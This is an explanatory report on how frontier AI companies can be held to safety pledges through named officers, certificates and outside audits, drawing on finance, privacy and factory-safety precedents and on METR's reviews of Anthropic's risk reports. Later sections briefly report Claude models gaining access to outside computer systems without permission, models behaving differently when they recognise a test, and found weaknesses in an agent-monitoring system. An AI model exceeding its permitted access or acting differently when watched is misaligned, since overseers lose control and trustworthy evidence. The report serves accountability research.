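OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Head of Preparedness, who leads the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, according to Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI’s ‘head of preparedness’ role to tackle AI risks* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* reports that OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 at about $550,000 a year plus shares, and then hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Under the framework as OpenAI revised it in 2025, the chief executive or someone he designates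 makes the final decision on a release, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and the Head of Preparedness has no veto.

A committee of OpenAI's board has the power to stop a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the four-person committee could ask the company to delay a release until safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised the US government's AI testing centre, joined the committee and the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit parent in September 2026.

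Google DeepMind uses groups rather than one officer. In 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by Helen King and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as people across most tasks.) Its framework sends the plan for a dangerous model to "appropriate" governance bodies, such as these two councils. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision to a leadership team that it does not name. Neither company gives outsiders a single person to ask about who approved a particular model.

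### Board committees and the European code

The 2026 White House accord puts responsibility on a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee is meant to keep safety from being a purely technical matter inside the engineering organisation. The accord requires the committee to be independent but doesn't define independence, and it asks no individual to sign anything. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

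The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into more detail about who does what. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, and the code's safety chapter covers the most powerful ones. A company that signs this chapter must divide four duties among its people:

- A supervisory body, such as a board committee, oversees the company's handling of severe risks.
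- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work on risk, and must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the supervisory body assurance that the process works.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The third duty would rule out an executive with Kaplan's mix of roles, though Anthropic could comply by assigning that duty to someone else. The code leaves the public with little to check, because companies deal with the EU's AI Office and need not publish the names.

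### Facebook under two orders

Facebook, now Meta, has been subject to both weak and strong versions of these arrangements. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused the company of misleading users about privacy. The 2012 order that settled the case required Facebook to run a privacy programme, make at least one employee responsible for it and hire an outside assessor to report on it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as the assessor.

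In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz app to collect data about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan might have obtained the data of up to 87 million. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from the *Guardian* in December 2015. At Facebook's request, Kogan and the consultancy certified that they had deleted all the data.

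In its next report, covering February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. In March 2018 journalists revealed the scale of the affair, and Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed despite the certificates. Cambridge Analytica denied this.

Nobody had verified the deletion certificates. PwC's report was clean because PwC tested controls that Facebook itself had described. For part of that time Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends, so a control could work as designed and still let the data out. The order did not require Facebook's designated privacy staff to tell the public about the incident, and the public learned of it from the press.

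In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter order. The table combines the 2012 terms with the new ones, which the FTC described in its announcement and set out further in a fact sheet.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible staff | At least one designated employee | Compliance officers whom a board privacy committee approves and only that committee can remove |
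| Certificates to the FTC | No regular ones | Mark Zuckerberg and the officers separately certify the privacy programme every quarter and overall compliance every year |
| Outside assessor | Reports every two years | Also gathers its own evidence, and meets the committee every quarter without management |
| Penalty for a false certificate | None specific to a signer | Civil and criminal penalties for the individual |

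The FTC also protected the committee. Shareholders can remove a member without cause only by a two-thirds vote, and the FTC (2019) majority pointed out that Zuckerberg controls fewer votes than that. An independent nominating committee appoints the members. Anthropic's nominating arrangement is looser. KSL reports that the company is using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, although the trust still elects most of the board.

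Because Zuckerberg and the officers certify separately, an officer who disagrees with him can withhold a signature, and the FTC would notice. Under the order, Facebook's vendors that hold personal data must also certify every year that they follow the company's privacy rules, according to JD Supra. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it released Facebook's executives from liability for what they had already done.

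The new checks have found more problems than the old ones. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, citing several gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found in its privacy programme. The FTC also alleged that some developers kept access to users' data until mid-2020, after Facebook had promised to cut them off. Meta called the move a political stunt. The FTC brought its case against the company, not the people who had signed the certificates. It is hard to tell whether the certificates themselves revealed any problems, because they go to the FTC and the order does not require anyone to publish them.

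### Executives who sign the accounts

American executives have signed certificates about their companies' accounts since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The chief executive and the finance chief of a listed company certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Executives who knowingly sign a false certificate risk a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if they do so wilfully. Many finance chiefs first ask the managers below them to sign similar statements.

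Shortly before the Act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August 2002. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that companies' share prices rose when their executives certified and that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, a sign that traders felt better informed. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied the same order and found no difference in the market's reaction to companies that certified and those that did not. Both studies measured what investors believed, so they could not show whether the accounts became more accurate.

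*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examines company accounts from 1987 onwards. Before the Act, companies increasingly used accounting estimates to make their profits look better. Afterwards they did this much less, but more often used real business decisions for the same purpose, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study compares periods, and stricter rules for auditors arrived at the same time, so it can't show that the certificates alone caused the improvement. The shift from estimates to business decisions is the more useful finding for AI. If an officer certifies only that the company tested every model it released, the company has an incentive to take its risks with models it uses internally.

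Signers also miss many problems. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness at the time, and that share fell over the years.

### A manager for every area

British bank regulators settle in advance who is responsible for what. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could escape blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to a collective decision. Since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, banks have needed a regulator's approval before appointing anyone to a senior post. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing that someone is responsible for every area. If something goes wrong, the regulator can penalise the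 responsible manager only if it proves that they failed to take reasonable steps. An earlier plan would have put the burden of proof on the manager.

The most relevant case for AI companies is TSB's move to a new computer system in April 2018, which left many of the bank's customers unable to access their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had done too little to test the supplier's assurances and make sure it was ready to run the new system. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

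In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of surveyed firms reported that the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. The firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey had no comparison group, so the figure mostly shows that firms had accepted the regime.

### How a signature loses its value

An officer who cannot stop a release may know about a problem but be unable to act on it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff who raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. Publishing certificates on a regular schedule would give even an officer without a veto some leverage, because outsiders would notice a missing one.

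A certificate limited to "to my knowledge" protects both honest signers who were deceived and signers who deliberately avoided asking. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate rules. The company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but he said he had not known, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. The remedy is to have signers also state which records they read, whom they questioned and on what dates, because it is much easier to prove that this account is false than to prove that the signer knew the certificate was false.

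An officer paid in company shares can lose money by making the right decision. KSL gives Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, an officer with a 0.01% stake would hold $150 million in shares, so a delay that cut the price by 2% would cost them $3 million, more than five times the salary OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness. Research on company accounts is less clear-cut. *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting* (Burns and Kedia, 2006) found that chief executives whose stock options gained more from a rising share price were more likely to misreport, but found no such effect for ordinary shares. *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) compared similar companies and found no sign that chief executives with stronger share incentives had more irregularities.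 Option holders gain when the price rises but have less to lose than shareholders when a scandal lowers it. Making a safety officer hold any shares for several years would therefore help, although a fixed salary would avoid tying their pay to the share price at all.

### When an officer leaves

People leave jobs for many reasons, so an unexplained departure is only modest evidence of trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of safety officers leave in a given year at companies that keep their pledges and 30% at companies that break them. A reader who thought there was a 40% chance that a company had broken its pledge should raise that to 57% after learning that its officer had left.

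OpenAI moved its previous head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). This could mean that the company cared less about preparedness, or that it wanted a strong researcher elsewhere. That September, OpenAI announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer on the safety committee, and a spokesperson declined to say why. His departure was probably good news, since the committee is supposed to check his decisions.

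An explanation that the officer can contradict would be far more informative. Suppose 12% of officers at companies that broke a pledge leave over a safety dispute and confirm it publicly, compared with 1% at other companies. Such a case should raise the reader's estimate that the company broke a pledge from 40% to 89%. A routine departure whose explanation the officer doesn't dispute would then barely change the estimate. American listed companies already follow a similar rule for directors. If a director resigns over a disagreement, the company must describe it in a public filing and include any letter the director has written about it.

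### What to ask for

A demand for a responsible officer should name five features:

- The company publishes the officer's name, the date of appointment and any other jobs they hold there. An officer who also runs model development should hand the safety post to someone else.
- The officer can stop a release, and the company's written policy gives them that power even if the chief executive disagrees. If the board can overrule the officer, it should do so in writing and tell the public that it has.
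- The officer reports directly to a board committee, meets it regularly without management present, and can lose the post only by the committee's decision.
- The officer signs and publishes a certificate at fixed intervals and before each major release. It cites the dated text of the pledge, lists exceptions and describes what the officer checked.
- The company announces within a few days that the officer has left or changed jobs, gives the reason, and publishes the officer's own account if they wish to add one. No confidentiality or severance agreement should prevent them from writing it.

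## What an outside audit checks and how much it assures

An outside auditor doesn't work for the company and can examine the evidence directly, whereas an officer who signs a certificate is an employee who depends on what colleagues pass on. In the invented example above, a clean audit raised a reader's confidence from 60% to 87%. A real audit can raise it by much more or much less, depending on what the auditor saw and what they compared it with.

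### From the claim to the published report

Suppose a company says that between 1 January and 30 June only staff whose jobs required it could open the weights of its unreleased models. The auditor starts by establishing what the claim covers. The company may keep copies of the weights on test machines or with a cloud provider, and the claim gives little assurance if it leaves those out.

The auditor then needs criteria, because "required" is too vague to test. The criteria might require a manager to approve each person in writing, the company to remove access within two working days when someone changes jobs, and a security team to review the whole list every quarter. A company that writes the criteria to fit what it already does will pass, as Facebook did with PwC.

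*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) divides the evidence an auditor might access into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and published policies, shows how a company means to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how it has turned those intentions into routines. Operational information, such as staff interviews, shows whether people follow the routines. Technical information comes from the code and monitoring systems. In the example, an auditor could learn from an organisation chart who should approve access to the weights, but would need the permission settings and logs to learn who could open them.

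To test the two-day rule, the auditor can compare the personnel department's list of who left or changed jobs, and when, with the storage system's record of when each person lost access. Any gap of more than two working days is a breach. If there are too many records to read, the auditor picks a random sample rather than letting the company choose one.

The auditor then sends the company a draft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while protecting the conclusions from pressure. This stage can also lead the company to revise its own document. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, received one version of an Anthropic report on 11 February 2026 and a revised one on 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix on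 how the two reviews differ, so readers can see which criticisms the revision answered.

The company responds to the audit by accepting or disputing each finding and saying when it will fix the problem. If the auditor found that four former contractors kept access for three weeks, the company might reply that none of them opened the files. The auditor should check the logs before publishing that reply.

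Accountants express the result as one of four opinions. An unqualified opinion means the claim holds in all important respects, and a qualified opinion means it holds except for a named problem. An adverse opinion means the claim is wrong. A disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide. The four contractors would probably lead to a qualified opinion, while two months of missing logs could lead to a disclaimer. AI evaluators have not agreed on such terms, so readers have to work out from the text which of the four an evaluator means.

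Brundage and colleagues want the audit's final report to state the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would give the board the full text and allow a summary or redacted version for the public. The contract determines who may make the cuts, and that choice can matter as much as the audit itself.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not a guarantee. The auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the company met the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that do not fit together, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The auditor then states the conclusion in negative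 form, saying that nothing came to their attention that suggests the claim is false. Auditors of American listed companies give reasonable assurance on the annual accounts and limited assurance on the quarterly ones.

The thoroughness of an audit can make a large difference to how much a clean report assures. Suppose 60 of 100 companies kept their pledge, and 95% of those get a clean report at either level of checking. If a limited check misses half of the 40 broken pledges, a clean report raises a reader's confidence that a company kept its pledge from 60% to 74%. If a more thorough check misses only a tenth of them, confidence rises to 93%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the miss rate for audits of AI companies.

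A document's title is a poor guide to how much assurance it gives. Homewood and colleagues use "review" for checks against a company's own voluntary standards and note that audits tend to be more formal and to give more assurance. An evaluator can also sound confident after a light check. It is safest to ignore the title and look for a description of the work.

### Compliance, adequacy and model tests

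A company might promise to test each model for hacking ability before release and to add safeguards if the model is dangerous. Outsiders can check three things about that promise.

| Check | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the company test every model before release, and add the safeguards when its rules called for them? | Test logs, release dates, approvals |
| Adequacy audit | Would these tests notice a dangerous model, and would these safeguards stop an attacker? | Test designs, the company's reasoning, attempts to defeat the safeguards |
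| Model test | What could this model do on these tasks on these dates? | The model's results |

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 was a model test. Such a test becomes part of an audit only when someone compares the result with a claim. A month later, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. One METR staff member and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, ran the test and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Their findings help show whether the monitoring system is adequate, but not whether OpenAI is keeping its safety pledges.

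Compliance audits of whole safety frameworks are the rarest of the three, although they show most directly whether a company kept its pledges. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission them.

### Six choices in a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues set out six questions that a company must answer before such a review, and suggest minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive answers to each. In the table, the "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. A control framework is a list of specific, checkable rules, like the three for access to model weights.

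| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant risks |
| What can they consider? | Structural information | Structural and procedural information, and staff interviews | All four kinds of information |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a light control framework | Against a full control framework |
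| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key stakeholders | A summary, with detailed results for key stakeholders |
| What happens after a breach? | No delay to any work | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until the company complies in key areas |
| When do reviews happen? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

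A company could also hire a law firm or a security firm, or have the reviewer score how mature each of its processes is instead of checking individual rules.

A minimalist review gives the public almost no assurance. A reviewer who reads only policies and charts cannot tell whether anyone follows the policies, and the company need only announce that the review happened, which it could do even if it failed. Staff interviews, which are added at the more ambitious level, are probably the best single improvement. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they had not reported to senior managers, although others may censor themselves in front of an outsider.

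Even the comprehensive version happens only once a year, and its detailed results aren't made public. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Homewood and colleagues list event-triggered reviews as an option but include them in none of the three packages. An annual review without such triggers is too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year.

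Companies also legitimately worry about letting auditors in, because attackers could steal an auditor's notes. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they reached no sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues recommend precautions such as logging which files the reviewers open and showing the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room.

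### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can establish. Miles Brundage works at the auditing institute AVERI, and several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them have an interest in more audits being done. However, they place their own field's best work on the lowest level.

At low assurance levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and looks at the whole company. The auditor can rule out material deception only at AAL-4. The durations in the table are rough estimates based on METR's own engagements, which have lasted from a few weeks to about 11 weeks. No real AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit exists to base an estimate on.

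| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Duration | What could still be hidden | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information about particular systems, and heavy reliance on the company's statements | Weeks | Problems in other systems or teams, and documents the company left out | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
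| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on statements, and a view of risks across the company | Months | Records that staff falsified or kept outside the systems the auditor saw | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across systems, processes and risks | Probably continuing access | A careful, organised deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out material deception | Probably permanent access | Only matters too small to change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

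AAL-4 is out of reach because, to be sure that a company has no undisclosed dangerous model, an auditor would have to account for what all of its computers were doing. Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials to make the top levels possible.

Since January, Anthropic has given six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Arrangements like this could support an AAL-2 audit if the researchers use them to examine the whole company, but breadth alone isn't enough. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. The companies had no power to approve what METR published, but METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had not designed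 the exercise to provide robust accountability.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

The longest public series of outside reviews at any AI company covers Anthropic's reports on the danger from its own models. METR's reviews mostly test adequacy, meaning whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusion. The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not negligible. METR read drafts with and without redactions, and both sides revised their documents several times. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

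In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic supplied the revised text of 3 March during the review, and METR expected the public version to follow that text.

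METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic had claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR saw additional non-public material, used some it had kept from the earlier review, and concluded that the report's section on this risk did not adequately support the claim.

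Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research without fully automating it.

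METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. This agreement in May does not show that Anthropic had good grounds for its claim in February, when it had to decide what to do with the model, although a reader who saw only METR's conclusion would think that Anthropic had passed. If the model had been more dangerous, the same survey might have looked equally reassuring.

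METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make to the text. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* of August 2026, has a section on a changed threshold for automated AI research and another on changes to how the company handles reviews.

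In that August report Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. A week later, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. By then Anthropic had announced broader access for evaluators, and METR expected different terms for its later work.

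METR's two documents of 5 November 2026 rest on far more evidence. In August, Anthropic had written that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two, and that the company called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was, and outsiders could not have known this without the private text.

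METR also interviewed Anthropic employees and used internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR concluded that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. METR's staff did not fully agree, and they warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work. They also acknowledged that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

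In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters for compliance as well as adequacy, because a company that misjudges whether it has crossed a threshold may also misapply the policy tied to it.

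The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. His argument about helping competitors is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

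### How to read an audit report

The scope lists the models, sites and risks the auditor examined. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 by the time the review appeared, so the review is not a verdict on the company's current models. An audit's findings apply only up to the end of the period the auditor examined, which can be months before the date on the cover.

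Exclusions are easy to overlook because authors often put them in a single sentence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside computer systems without permission. Four is not the total, because the assessment leaves out an incident that the British government's AI Security Institute reported while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic disclosed this and said it would assess the case separately.

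The qualifications in an audit report show how far the auditor stands behind its conclusion. In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic but said it would likely have disagreed if it had to rely on the original evidence alone. A company that quotes only the agreement leaves out the more informative part. A statement about redactions is also useful to readers. METR reserves the right to say whether a company cut anything and whether the missing material affected METR's findings.

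A company's statement that it found no breach is only as reliable as its search. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts (records of what its models did). The automated search had missed some transcripts from tests in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The July report omitted that incident because the search was incomplete, not because staff had lied.

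Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". This is much stronger evidence than the July scan provided, but it doesn't rule out milder cases or any that the initial scan missed.

Auditors who cannot read everything take samples, but sampling is a bad way to find rare events. If 10 of 30,000 sessions contain a breach and an auditor reads 300 at random, there is about a 90% chance that the sample contains no breaches. If 300 sessions contained a breach, the chance of missing them all would be only about 5%. A clean sample is good evidence that breaches are uncommon but poor evidence that none occurred. For rare events, the auditor learns more by planting harmless test cases and counting how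 many the company's monitoring catches.

### What model tests cannot settle

An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test and reported the right score without learning whether the score reflects what the model can do. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, but failure is harder to interpret, because a better prompt, better tools or more attempts might have changed the result. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, but an attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

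Small choices in test design can also change the result. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A test may also measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need help. Tests with a single question miss users who work up to a harmful request over a long conversation.

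Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also warns that abilities could change suddenly as models get larger, in which case testing this year's model would reveal little about next year's. Tests also become less useful once models solve nearly all the tasks, because the scores can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had reached that point by August, according to the security blog's commentary.

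Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks the science does not yet justify the current enthusiasm for auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. She adds that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify.

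Her objection is strong against audits of adequacy but much weaker against audits of compliance. An auditor with access to the logs can establish whether, before the release date, the company ran the promised test on the model it released, even if the test is crude.

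## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

An auditor who has seen every log can still write a misleading report, and has a reason to if the company chose the auditor, pays the fee and could hire someone else next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from India, where economists changed how factories got their pollution auditors and then measured the factories' pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

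The state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to commission an outside audit every year. Under the old system, each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditor sampled the factory's smoke and wastewater and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator, which could close a factory or cut off its electricity. Factories therefore wanted low readings, and auditors who reported high ones risked losing the work.

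In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator from 2009. They took 473 factories and drew lots to put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory had no say in the choice.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory could neither bargain over it nor withhold it.
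- Independent engineers went back and re-measured a random sample of about a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Re-checking only a fifth of the readings still deters an auditor from falsifying many of them. If each reading has a 20% chance of a re-check, the engineers have an 89% chance of re-measuring at least one of ten falsified readings.

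Under the old rules, auditors reported readings that clustered just below the legal limits, although the true figures were usually higher. In 29% of audits, they falsely reported that a factory met the limit for particulate matter, the airborne dust that damages lungs. Across all pollutants, auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the readings they reported were 50% to 70% higher. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones. The old system therefore made auditors dishonest, and replacing them would probably have changed little.

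The factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

The researchers changed assignment, payment and re-checking together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them mattered most. The regulator in Gujarat could also shut factories down, while AI evaluators mostly report to readers without that power, so a more honest report on an AI company might change its behaviour less than the trial results suggest.

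### Factory certificates and the Bangladesh Accord

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A local subcontractor had inspected the site for RINA. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but the barred windows were a hazard whatever the cause of the fire, and the inspectors could have seen them. They might have missed the locked exits, because managers can unlock doors for a visit they know about.

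In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the clothing factories inside, but checking the building's structure was not part of their task.

Within weeks, clothing brands and two international trade union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding contract that came to cover about 1,600 factories. The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to what they bought, and the factories did not choose the inspectors. Brands and unions had equal votes on the committee that ran the scheme. The Accord published each factory's inspection report and repair plan, and brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make the repairs.

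The first round of inspections covered about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. Five years after the signing, the factories had fixed roughly 85% of the original hazards, though many had missed their deadlines. The scheme had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these repairs would have happened anyway. But inspectors working for a factory's customers had less reason to overlook hazards such as locked doors than inspectors working for the factory.

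*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) supports this with data from nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when they had visited the factory before. The study did not assign auditors at random, so other differences between the factories could explain part of the pattern. The result about repeat visits suggests a risk for embedded evaluators, who may spend years among the same colleagues.

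AI companies mostly choose and pay their own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat once did with their auditors, though some evaluators refuse the money. Businesses that buy access to AI models could jointly pay for evaluations and buy only from companies that fix the problems found, as clothing brands did for factory safety in Bangladesh.

### Who picks and pays the AI evaluators

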